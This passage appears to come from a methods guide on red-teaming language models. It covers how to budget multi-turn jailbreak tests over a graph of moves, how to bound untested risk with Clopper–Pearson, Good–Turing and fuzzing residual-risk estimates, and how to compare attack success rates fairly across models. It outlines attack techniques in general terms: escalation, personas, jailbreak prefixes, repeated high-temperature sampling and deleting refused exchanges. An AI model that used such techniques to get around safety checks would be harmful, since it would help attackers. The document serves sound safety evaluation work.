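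| Human testers | Finding moves that are not on the list | Hours spent, ideas tried and abandoned, new moves, and disagreements with the judge |

With a budget equivalent to 1,000 conversations, the sweep gets 400, enough to run the 171-conversation set of triples twice, with 58 left to replace conversations that end early. The sweep should come first, partly because its results can guide the adaptive search. Its results are also easier to use in statistical estimates, since the adaptive search chooses tests based on earlier results.

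The adaptive search could use half of its 400 conversations on near misses and half on the least-tested branches, including some it has dropped. ASPIRE's log is a good model for tracking how well each branch has been tested. It is a graph of the routes an attack might take through the agent, with each edge marked as untested, supported, blocked, conditional or saturated and the evidence attached. In one example, the agent read the planted text in all four tests and went on to the email tool in two, while the route into its memory had not yet been tested. When an attempt fails, He and colleagues record where it stalled rather than treating the failure as proof of security.

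The share for human testers is worth keeping because people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, doesn't consider, as Wallace and colleagues say in the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI still uses human and outside testers, even though it reports that GPT-Red broke 84% of the scenarios in a replica of a public competition, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red had an advantage in that comparison because it could try its attacks on the target before submitting one. Without that access, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people, and with it GPT-5.5 did much better. The competition also fixed the scenarios and goals in advance, so it could not measure whether people are better at thinking of new ones.

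Human testers should therefore spend little time on the listed moves and most of it looking for approaches that would get the label "other". When they find one that works, the team can add it to the list as a ninth move. That creates 17 new ordered pairs, which the next sweep can cover in five conversations.

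## Estimating the risk in what was not tested

A budget of 1,000 conversations covers at most about 3% of the 32,768 five-move paths in the eight-move example. Testers who pick their paths at random can still estimate how often the rest would fail, just as a poll of 1,000 voters can give an estimate for a whole country. Attacks that have no path in the graph need a different method, because there is no list of them to sample from. The usual approach is to look at how often testing still finds new kinds of failure.

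### Drawing conversations at random

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM*, developed the most complete method for untested paths, C3LLM, and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It works like this:

1. Take a harmful goal from HarmBench. The main study used 68 of these scenarios, 28 on chemical and biological harm and 40 on cybercrime.
2. Have language models name people or books connected with the goal and write five related but less harmful questions about each. Keep 20 sets, which gives 100 questions.
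3. Draw an edge between two questions if the similarity of their embeddings is between 0.4 and 0.8, so that they are related without being near-copies.
4. Draw 50 sequences of five different questions according to a fixed sampling rule.
5. Send each sequence to the target model, and have GPT-4o judge whether any of the five replies gives away the harmful goal.
6. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate.

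The researchers used four sampling rules:

| Rule | How it picks the questions |
|---|---|
| Random questions | Every unused question is equally likely, and edges don't matter. Each question has a 20% chance of carrying a jailbreak prefix, a generic text meant to stop the model refusing |
| Plain path | Pick the last question at random, then work backwards along edges |
| Path to the target | The same, but the last question must be similar to the harmful goal |
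| Adaptive path | Start anywhere and follow edges. After an answer, questions closer to the goal get 2.5 times the weight of the others. After a refusal, the weights swap |

These are the median intervals for the cybercrime scenarios:

| Target model | Random questions | Plain path | Path to the target | Adaptive path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
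| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

All six models are now old, but the table shows how much the result depends on the sampling rule. Claude Sonnet 4 failed far more often on connected paths than on random questions, while DeepSeek-R1 did the opposite. The jailbreak prefixes probably explain much of this, since only the random rule used them and they worked mainly on the weaker models. The result also depends on the subject. On the chemical and biological scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4's median interval was 0.1% to 10.6% under every rule.

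Wang and colleagues also compared their intervals with simpler tests on the same questions. Of the 1,632 intervals (one for each combination of 68 scenarios, four rules and six models), 1,078 (66%) had a lower end more than five percentage points above the failure rate for questions sent one at a time. That comparison favours the conversations, because each gives the model five chances to fail instead of one. When the comparison was with fixed five-question conversations, only 173 intervals (11%) had a lower end that far above the failure rate. This is a demanding test, because the intervals are often almost 30 points wide. Still, the main benefit of random sampling here seems to be that it provides a margin of error, not that it finds much higher failure rates.

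The results were fairly stable when the size of the question set or the similarity limits changed, though this was checked on only one scenario.

### What zero failures in 50 means

The intervals come from the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way of putting limits on a rate after a fixed number of trials. The upper limit is the failure rate at which testers would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing so few failures. The lower limit is the rate at which they would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing so many. If none of 50 conversations fails, the upper limit *p* satisfies:

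(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.071

This is where Nova Premier's 7.1% comes from. More than half of the cybercrime scenarios produced no failures under two of the rules. The median doesn't reflect the other scenarios, some of which may be much worse.

One hundred questions make 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 ordered sequences of five, or about 9 billion. The formula doesn't use that number, so 50 random conversations give the same bound for 9 billion sequences as for 9 million. This is a strength of random sampling, but it also means the bound can easily mislead.

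The 7.1% is a limit on the average failure rate. Under the random rule, it could mean that every sequence fails 7.1% of the time, or that 640 million sequences always fail and 8.4 billion never do. Fifty conversations can't distinguish between these cases, but the difference matters to an attacker, who needs only one sequence that works and can reuse or share it. The bound applies only to someone who draws conversations from the stated distribution, not to someone who picks the worst path.

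If the failure rate is 7.1%, an attacker who draws 50 new conversations by the same rule has a 97.5% chance of finding at least one failure. A team that wants an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate needs 368 conversations without a failure, or 3,688 for a limit of 0.1%.

The bound also covers only failures that the judge detects. If the judge misses one failure in five, a 7.1% limit on recorded failures becomes a limit of about 8.9% on real ones.

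The calculation assumes that the 50 conversations are drawn independently from the same distribution. C3LLM's adaptive rule meets this assumption because it reacts only to replies within the current conversation. A tester who notices a near miss in conversation 12 and follows it up in conversation 13 violates the assumption.

The guarantee holds only for the distribution the testers sampled from, so readers need to know exactly how the samples were drawn. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for specifying this in *Lumos*. A Lumos program defines a graph, a method for randomly picking part of it, and a template that turns the pick into a prompt. A second team could check or alter such a program more easily than a description in prose. The researchers rewrote C3LLM's path rule in the language. They argue that with so many possible prompts some failures are inevitable,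 so testers should bound the probability of failure instead of trying to prove that there are none.

### Bounding every transition

An average over the whole graph can hide a single bad transition, so a team might prefer a separate bound on the failure rate for each of the 64 ordered pairs of moves. Only the upper limit matters here, so the team can use a one-sided 95% bound. If a transition fails 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 59 trials is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A team that sees no failures in 59 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Testing each of the 64 transitions 59 times, with four transitions in each conversation, takes at least 944 conversations.

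Each of these bounds has its own 5% chance of being wrong. If all 64 transitions really failed 5% of the time, about three of them would still get through 59 trials without a failure, and the team would wrongly report them as safer than they are. To be 95% confident that all 64 bounds hold together, the team can divide the permitted error by 64, which is known as a Bonferroni correction:

| Limit on each transition | Each bound taken separately | All 64 bounds together |
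|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 clean trials, 944 conversations | 140 clean trials, 2,240 conversations |
| 1% | 299 clean trials, 4,784 conversations | 712 clean trials, 11,392 conversations |

The correction works even if the 64 transitions are related to each other, but it requires the repeated trials of any one transition to be independent. A team can easily violate this requirement. A conversation that uses a persona three times in a row contains the transition from persona to persona twice, and both trials share the same history. Repeating one message 59 times gives a bound for that message, which may be a poor guide to other wordings of the same move. If a team runs the same 16 conversations 59 times, each transition always follows the same earlier turns. Testers should therefore choose the wording and the earlier moves at random, and describe how they did it.

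These figures are minimums and assume that the model never fails during testing. One failure in 59 trials raises the upper limit to about 8%, and the team then needs 93 trials in total to bring it back below 5%.

### From single turns to whole conversations

A low failure rate per turn can still add up to a high one over a conversation. Liu and colleagues, who used clusters of conversations as nodes instead of moves, work out the relationship in their framework MTCR (Multi-Turn Certified Robustness). If the chance of staying safe is at least *p* in every turn, whatever happened before, then:

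chance of staying safe for k turns ≥ pᵏ

With *p* = 0.95, this guarantees 0.60 over ten turns, 0.36 over 20 and 0.08 over 50. A developer who wants a guarantee of at least 0.90 can allow at most two turns.

The phrase "whatever happened before" is essential. In MTCR, *p* is the worst case over all safe conversation states and all messages the attacker is allowed to send. The 5% limits in the table above are averages over the histories the testers sampled. Multiplying them would give 0.95⁴, or 81%, for the four transitions of a path, but an attacker could steer the conversation into a history where one of those transitions fails far more often. Jordan's results on refused requests suggest that such differences between histories can be large.

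Liu and colleagues improve on the simple product by treating turns within a cluster separately from turns that move between clusters. In one of their examples, a conversation of 20 turns changes cluster three times. The chance of staying safe is 0.98 for a turn within a cluster and 0.7 for a change. The guaranteed chance that the whole conversation stays safe is then 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 0.24, compared with 0.12 from applying a worst case of 0.9 to every turn. The improved guarantee is still far too weak for most purposes. They also prove that any improvement on the simple product requires some assumption about structure, because the simple product is exact when every turn is independent.

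The larger limitation is that MTCR's formal guarantee covers only small edits to a reference message, five characters in the main experiments. It doesn't cover personas, fictional settings or even ordinary rewording. When the researchers also ran gradually escalating attacks, the models stayed safe 19 to 30 percentage points more often than the bound required. This is reassuring about those attacks, but the guarantee still doesn't cover them. MTCR's arithmetic is therefore more useful than its certificates to a team whose graph consists of other kinds of moves.

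### Failure types that nobody has seen

Now suppose that testers may use any approach they like, so their conversations can leave the graph. They collect 400 failures, sort them into types, and find that 24 of the types occurred exactly once. How likely is it that the next failure will be of a new type? This probability is called the missing mass, and the standard estimate of it, published by I. J. Good in 1953 and based on an idea of Alan Turing's, is:

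missing mass ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of observations = 24 ÷ 400 = 6%

Any of the 400 failures could have been the last one found. It would then have been a new type only if none of the others shared its type, which is true of 24 of the 400. The last failure would therefore have been a new type 6% of the time, and the next failure should be new about as often.

The mathematics confirms this. If type *i* has probability pᵢ, the chance of missing it in *N* independent draws is (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ, so:

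expected missing mass after N draws = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

expected number of types seen once = Σ N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

Dividing the second line by *N* gives the expected missing mass after *N* − 1 draws. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore too high on average, by at most 1/*N*.

A single estimate can be much further off. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same estimate for facts that appear only once in training data, and they state a guarantee that follows from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than:

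1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ N)

For 400 failures and 95% confidence, this comes to about 0.26. The team can therefore guarantee only that the missing mass is between 0% and 32%. The actual error is usually much smaller, since the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of types. But reducing the guaranteed error to five percentage points would take more than 10,000 failures, and a team testing a strong model may not find 400.

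The 6% is a share of failures, not of conversations. If the 400 failures came from 10,000 conversations, and no conversation produced more than one type, the chance that the next conversation reveals a new type is 24 in 10,000, or 0.24%. At that rate, a service with a million similar conversations a day would at first have about 2,400 failures daily of types not found in testing.

Nor is the missing mass the share of types still missing. Ecologists, who face the same problem when they count species, estimate the number of missing types from the types seen once (f₁) and twice (f₂):

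missing types ≈ f₁² ÷ 2f₂

If 12 types occurred exactly twice, this gives 24² ÷ 24 = 24 missing types, which together would account for only 6% of failures. In theory, the formula tends to underestimate the number of missing types because it doesn't account for those so rare that the sample contains no evidence of them.

### Finer types give higher estimates

The Good–Turing estimate depends on what the team counts as a type. The same 400 failures might give:

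| How the team sorts failures | Types seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| By broad harmful topic | 0 | 0% |
| By topic and the way the model failed | 24 | 6% |
| By exact wording of the conversation | 400 | 100% |

Splitting types can never lower the estimate, because a type with one example can't be split, and a type with two examples may become two types with one each.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the effect on data from wearable motion sensors. They began with 14 states, one for each activity, and then added the angle of the sensor and the intensity of movement, which gave 44 and then 78 states. The measured gap in coverage rose each time. Their measure generalises the missing mass by counting everything that has appeared fewer than τ times:

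B(τ) = total probability of the states seen fewer than τ times

With τ = 1 this is the ordinary missing mass. With τ = 5 and a still finer set of states, the researchers found about 95% of the sensor data in thinly covered states, and the same share for diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions. They calculated both figures from observed frequencies, so strictly the figures describe their samples. A red team could use the same threshold to report what share of its failures belong to types with fewer than five examples, since one or two examples are rarely enough to test a repair.

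Coarse types can be falsely reassuring. Pal and colleagues point out that merging states can only hide gaps, so a coarse estimate is a lower bound on the finer one. A more useful definition distinguishes types by the fixes they need. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a failure could count as new if the fixes already in place would not prevent it. A developer can act on that definition, and two people are more likely to agree on whether a fix would prevent a failure than on whether two conversations are "similar". The team should choose its definition before looking at the results.

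### Residual risk in fuzzing

Software testers have used these estimates for longer, mainly in fuzzing, where a program called a fuzzer sends huge numbers of generated inputs to another program and checks for crashes. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats each input as an animal caught in a forest and each kind of program behaviour as a species. If a fuzzer has found no crashes, the chance that the next input produces a new kind of behaviour is an upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash. He calls the remaining chance of a crash residual risk.

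His main example is a widely used library for reading images:

| Time | Inputs | Program paths seen once | Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

There were no crashes at either point, so a tester with only the crash count would have learned nothing from the second 12 hours. The estimates show that new behaviour had become almost ten times rarer. Even 7 in a million is not negligible, because at that rate a fuzzer would find a new path about every minute and a half.

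The number of undiscovered paths was harder to estimate. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths and the species formula implied a total of about 6,400. After a week, the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was about 18% too high, although in theory the formula should underestimate the total.

Another problem arises when one test reveals several new things. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth test enters an unexplored region and runs about a thousand new pieces of code. The ordinary formula then gives 1,021 ÷ 100 = 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the tests that contain at least one thing seen only once. Three of the hundred tests do, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, the median error of this method was a fifth of the ordinary estimate's. Red teams should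 likewise count a long conversation that produces five new types of failure as one surprising conversation, because the failures probably depend on each other.

Some failures are also reachable only through other failures. For example, a model might give a dangerous answer only after it has accepted a false claim that no tester has yet tried. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) shows that these hidden failures need no separate allowance in the risk estimate. Users can encounter them only after reaching the undiscovered first failure, so the total probability of encountering them can't exceed the probability of reaching the first. This result is helpful for ordinary users, most of whom never reach the first failure, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time.

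### Checking the estimate repeatedly

Teams usually recalculate the risk estimate as they test, and stop when it looks low enough. Each check is another chance to get a low estimate by luck, so a 95% bound designed for a single check is no longer reliable by the time they stop.

Li and colleagues give an upper bound on the rate at which new failure types appear, and the bound stays valid however often the team checks it. The method uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that this rate is below some value *u*. The gambler's money grows by a factor of up to 1 + *u* after a test that finds no new type and shrinks after a test that finds one. If the rate is *u* or more, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the money reaches 20 dollars, the testers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below *u*.

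For *u* = 5% and the largest bet, this takes 62 tests in a row without a new type, three more than the 59 needed for a single check. The real method needs more tests because it divides the money among gamblers who start at different times and bet different amounts. It does this because new types are common early in testing, and nobody knows in advance when they will become rare.

On real sessions with coding agents, the bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks, and tighter even than the uncorrected version. The method also extends to cheap automated judges, with people checking only some of the labels.

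They aim to estimate risk under ordinary use, which a developer can often sample fairly. Red teams want to know about future attackers, of whom nobody has a representative sample. The same calculation on red-team data bounds the chance that this red team would find something new if it kept working in the same way.

### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

Good–Turing assumes independent draws from one unchanging distribution. An automated attacker that learns from its results violates both conditions, so the estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose an attacker finds one weakness and produces 400 successful variations of it, all of the same type. No type occurs exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is 0%, although the attacker has explored almost nothing. This kind of repetition can also flatten a saturation curve misleadingly. An attacker trained to prefer rare strategies would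 instead produce many types with one example each, which would push the estimate up.

Fuzzers have this problem too, because many of them save inputs that reached new code and build later inputs from them. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. The chance of finding a particular error rises during the search, so estimates based on earlier results can be too low. In one of Böhme's tests, ten minutes of fuzzing had reached 70.5% of a program's statements, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had found a way into new code.

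The errors caused by adaptive search are often tolerable in fuzzing. Across six programs and a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, Böhme found that these errors shrank as the number of inputs grew. Red teams shouldn't rely on this, because they have only hundreds or thousands of conversations, while a fuzzer has millions of inputs.

Li and colleagues' method can correct for adaptive choice of tasks if the difference between the test distribution and the target distribution is known. Knowing this difference is realistic when a program picks from a fixed list with recorded probabilities, but much less so when a language model writes new attacks, because the team would have to know how likely a real attacker is to write each one. The simpler solution is to set aside part of the budget for conversations drawn at random by a written rule, and to calculate the estimates from those alone.

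### Attacks the sampling could never produce

All of these estimates concern what the same process would find if it ran longer. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) use species counting to estimate how many useful prompt fragments they have yet to discover, and they attach the same condition to their figures.

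For security, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes residual risk as an estimate of the chance that an attacker finds something the tester missed, provided that the attacker has no more resources and no better tools than the tester. A red team that uses a small, cheap model to write its attacks therefore learns little about the risk from an attacker with a stronger one.

*Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) explains that software testers can analyze a program's code to find an upper limit on how much of it a fuzzer could ever reach. Conversational red teamers lack this partial check because a conversation has no source code from which to work out all the moves a person might try.

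Comparing the findings of two independent teams gives a rough estimate of how many failure types both missed. Suppose one team finds 30 types and another finds 20, with 15 in common. The first team found three quarters of the second team's types, so it has probably found about three quarters of all types, which suggests a total of 40. Together the teams found 35, so about five remain undiscovered. But if both teams learned their methods from the same papers, their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too low. Teams with different languages, backgrounds and tools give a better estimate, though they may still share blind spots.

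A sampling rule that draws only from the eight moves in the example will never produce an attack that uses any other move, such as planting misleading text that looks like a policy. The missing mass can therefore fall to zero while the model remains completely vulnerable to that attack.

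## Comparing models tested on the same graph

Buyers and developers tend to compare attack success rates to find out which of two models is safer, or whether a new version is safer than the last. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these comparisons are unsound. Testing both models on the same conversation graph fixes some of them, but others are unsound for reasons unrelated to which paths the testers tried.

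### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate. Just as doctors use the survival rate in a medical trial to predict what will happen to future patients, testers use the attacks they tried to estimate how often a wider population of attacks would succeed. Testers therefore have to specify that population: what attackers want and how often they want it, what counts as success, and what resources attackers have.

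Two ASRs can support a comparison if they have conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the ASRs estimate quantities that make sense to compare. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it recruited. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures what it is supposed to measure.

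An ASR can be invalid because of the requests themselves, however the model replies. An earlier study tested models on 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, and reported a very high ASR for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly acceptable in two. Many of the requests only asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden. A model that answered all ten would look unsafe partly because it gave acceptable help.

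### One attempt against the best of many

Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 comparison of two attack methods on a Llama 2 model. One method sent a plain request under many different decoding settings, which control how the model picks its next word, and had an ASR of 89%. The other attached an optimised string of characters to the request and had an ASR of 31%. But the first method drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a request in effect counted as a success if any of them was harmful. The second method got one response per request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures are weak evidence of which method is better.

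Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether the decoding settings mattered. They sent the same 100 requests to two Llama 2 models and collected 49 responses to each request under every setting. The average chance of success on a single attempt stayed at about 20%, except at the highest settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. The chance that at least one of the 49 attempts worked rose steadily with temperature.

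The ASR with many attempts can rise even if the ASR with one attempt stays the same. Suppose two requests out of ten always work and the other eight never do. The ASR is 20% with either one attempt or 49. If instead each of the ten requests works 20% of the time, the ASR is 20% with one attempt and almost 100% with 49. Higher temperatures moved the Llama models toward the second case by giving many requests that had never worked a small chance of working.

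Plain repetition is therefore a strong attack by itself. When the researchers sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% worked at least once. The best of 17 published attack methods reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the comparison is approximate.

The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer. In Song and colleagues' results for *MultiBreak*, one judge gave these ASRs:

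| Target model | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.8% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 93.8% |

A second judge produced the same reversal. Both rankings are correct, because Llama 3.1 8B is safer against someone who tries each script once and GPT-4.1-mini is safer against someone who keeps trying.

### What a shared graph fixes

Comparing two models' overall ASRs can be misleading if testers used a different mixture of attacks on each model, even if the number of attempts was equal. Suppose testers try two kinds of transition on both models. In an escalation, the tester asks for slightly more than on the previous turn. In a topic change, the tester switches subject and then returns.

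| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on escalation tests | 10% | 12% |
| Failure rate on topic-change tests | 2% | 3% |
| Share of tests that were escalation | 90% | 10% |
| Overall ASR | 9.2% | 3.9% |
| ASR with equal weights | 6% | 7.5% |

Model B's overall ASR is less than half of model A's, although model A is safer on both kinds of test. The reversal happens because most of model A's tests were of the kind that is harder to resist. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It can easily arise when a different team tests each model, or when an automated attacker repeats whatever works best on each one.

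A shared graph fixes this because testers label every test with its transition and can then apply the same weights to both models:

score = Σ (weight of transition × failure rate on that transition)

The weights add up to 1. Model A has the lower rate on both transitions, so it gets the better score under any weights, as long as they are the same for both models.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study of three Anthropic models, shows how large this effect can be. Franco's attacks mostly rewrote single messages instead of holding conversations, but the same arithmetic applies. He attacked Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of attack and Claude Fable 5.1 with only two of them. One of the two families used only on Opus 4.8 disguises a request with fixed templates and almost always fails. It made up 46,956 of the 66,954 attempts on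 that model. Pooling all attempts gives an ASR of 2.0% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, a fourfold difference. Franco sensibly bases his comparison on the two families that both models faced, with equal numbers of attempts, where the figures are 5.8% and 8.2%.

Labelling the tests doesn't make two transitions on the *same* model comparable. Model A's rates might be 10% and 2% because it is worse at resisting escalation, or only because the testers wrote better escalation messages. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point about comparing attack success rates across topics, where nobody has calibrated the requests to be equally difficult.

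### Weights are still a judgement

The choice of weights matters when each model does better on a different kind of test. For example, model A fails 10% of escalation tests and 2% of topic-change tests, while model C fails 6% and 5%. With equal weights, model A's overall failure rate is 6% and model C's is 5.5%. If escalation gets only a quarter of the weight, the rates are 4% and 5.25%, so the order reverses.

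Testing cannot settle which weights are right. Weights based on how often ordinary users make each transition are suited to measuring accidental harm. Weights based on what attackers do would be more relevant to misuse, but attackers will switch to whichever transition works best. Equal weights are simple, but they depend on how the team divided its moves, because splitting one move into two doubles its share.

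Testers can at least report the weight at which the ranking changes. Models A and C score the same when escalation has 3/7 of the weight, or about 43%. A reader who thinks escalation is more common than that should prefer model C, whatever weights the testers used.

### States that only one model reaches

Because a conversation's state depends partly on the model's replies, testers may reach some states on only one of the two models. Recording a 0% failure rate for the other model in those states would be wrong, because nobody tested it there.

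Comparing only the states that both models reach can also mislead. Suppose one model plays along with a persona half the time and then fails on 10% of direct requests. Another plays along 5% of the time and then fails on 30% of direct requests. Neither fails after refusing the persona. Once the persona is in place, the second model is three times as likely to fail. But a tester who starts a new conversation succeeds against the second model 1.5% of the time, compared with 5% for the first.

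Franco's results show a similar pattern. An automated attack that searches through many rewritten prompts succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5, but Fable 5 returned no reply much more often. Among attempts that got a reply, the success rates were 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5, and Franco concludes that most of Fable 5's advantage came from declining to engage.

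That is useful for a developer to know, but an attacker who gets no reply has still failed. The figures for answered attempts also aren't fully comparable, because the two models answered different sets of prompts. Testers should report how often each model reaches a state separately from how often it fails there. The main comparison should use pairs of moves, which the tester controls, and should count a conversation that ends early in full compliance as a failure, not as a missing test.

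### Judges that err more on one model

Using the same judge for both models isn't enough to make the comparison fair, because the judge may make more mistakes on one model's style of reply. If the judge catches a share *TPR* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *FPR* of harmless replies, then on average:

reported ASR = TPR × true failure rate + FPR × (1 − true failure rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models fail equally often and the judge is equally accurate on both. These error rates produce their figures:

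| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real failures the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless replies the judge flags | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

False alarms matter even more when failures are rare. Suppose both models really fail 2% of the time and the judge catches 90% of those failures. If the judge's false alarm rate is 1% on one model and 4% on the other, the reported ASRs will be 2.8% and 5.7%.

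Real judges' error rates differ between models by much more than this. In human-checked samples of Song and colleagues' data, the judge flagged 60% of a small DeepSeek model's harmless replies, 2% of Llama 3.1 8B's and none of GPT-4.1-mini's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 responses. On a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, one judge was right about 45% of the time for plain requests to a Llama model and 58% for the same kind of request to a Gemma model. Judges are probably more accurate than this in ordinary use, because the researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge.

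Several judges together are not necessarily more reliable. The same study found behaviours on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The rule for combining their votes can also change the result, as it did for Franco's panel of five judges:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
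| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the safest model under every voting rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly less safe than Fable 5.1 if one judge's vote is enough, but three times as safe if all five judges must agree.

Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, an attacker who gets 100 harmless replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports one comparison in which an attack that relies on many samples had the highest attack success rate before correction for judge errors and the lowest afterwards.

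Testers can make a similar correction by having people label a sample of each model's replies. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses such a sample to estimate the judge's two error rates and adjust the pass mark for a safety test. Rearranging the formula above gives an estimate of the true failure rate:

true failure rate ≈ (reported ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives the correct 50% for both models in the 46% and 60% example. The correction is much less precise for strong models. If people check 200 harmless replies and find six false alarms, the 95% interval for the judge's false alarm rate runs from about 1% to 6%, which is wider than the gap between many pairs of models.

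### Tools and other settings

A model's configuration can affect the results as much as the choice of model. Dou and Yang (2026), in *AJAR*, ran three automated multi-turn attackers against Llama 3.1 8B on 200 harmful goals. They tested the model first as a plain chatbot and then with access to simulated tools:

| Attacker | ASR without tools | ASR with tools | Goals gained | Goals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
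| ActorAttack | 51.0% | 56.0% | 42 | 32 |
| Crescendo | 91.0% | 78.0% | 11 | 37 |
| X-Teaming | 76.0% | 55.5% | 23 | 64 |

Tools helped one attacker and hindered the other two. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming depend on, while ActorAttack plans its roles at the start, so the interruptions affect it less. They didn't test this explanation directly. We also can't tell from these rows which attacker is best, because Crescendo's judge used different instructions from the judges for the other two.

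ActorAttack's ASR rose by only five percentage points, but the outcome changed for 74 of the 200 goals. Some of these changes may be random, since an automated attacker doesn't write the same messages every time. Still, a comparison between one model with tools and another without them would partly measure the effect of the tools. Assuming that tools always make a model easier to attack, or always harder, would not correct for this.

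The configuration should also specify how the tester may alter the conversation. AJAR can delete a refused exchange so that the target model no longer sees it. Without tools, X-Teaming's attack success rate was 76% when run under AJAR and 65% in its original version. The AJAR version succeeded on 47 goals where the original failed, and it deleted at least one exchange before succeeding on 36 of them. A team comparing two models must therefore allow deletions on both or on neither.

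### Fixed scripts and adaptive testers

Fixed scripts are the easiest way to give two models the same test, and another team can repeat them exactly. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) notes that an adaptive attacker instead writes different prompts for each model and may use a different amount of computing on each. But scripts become less effective as developers fix the weaknesses they exploit. Franco's fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so using only those would have missed nearly all of the failures that his adaptive attacks found. Developers can also train a new version on published scripts, deliberately or by accident, and it might then score better only because of that training.

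Scripts for conversations have the further problem that they can't react to the model's replies. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, measured the effect in a test of whether models keep track of a user's changing requirements, which isn't a safety test. A simulated user normally reacts to each model's replies. For cases where one model passed and another failed, the researchers took the user's messages from one model's conversation and replayed them to the other:

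| Replayed conversation | Results that changed to match the source |
|---|---|
| From a model that had passed, to one that had failed | 45.8% |
| From a model that had failed, to one that had passed | 54.2% |
| From the model's own earlier run | 3.6% |

Copying the source model's replies as well as the user's messages raised the first two figures to 62.5% and 60.4%. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for models that call software functions during a conversation, suggests one reason. A model that sees good answers in its history may imitate them and do better than it would without them. In safety tests, a model could likewise imitate another model's compliant replies if the script includes them.

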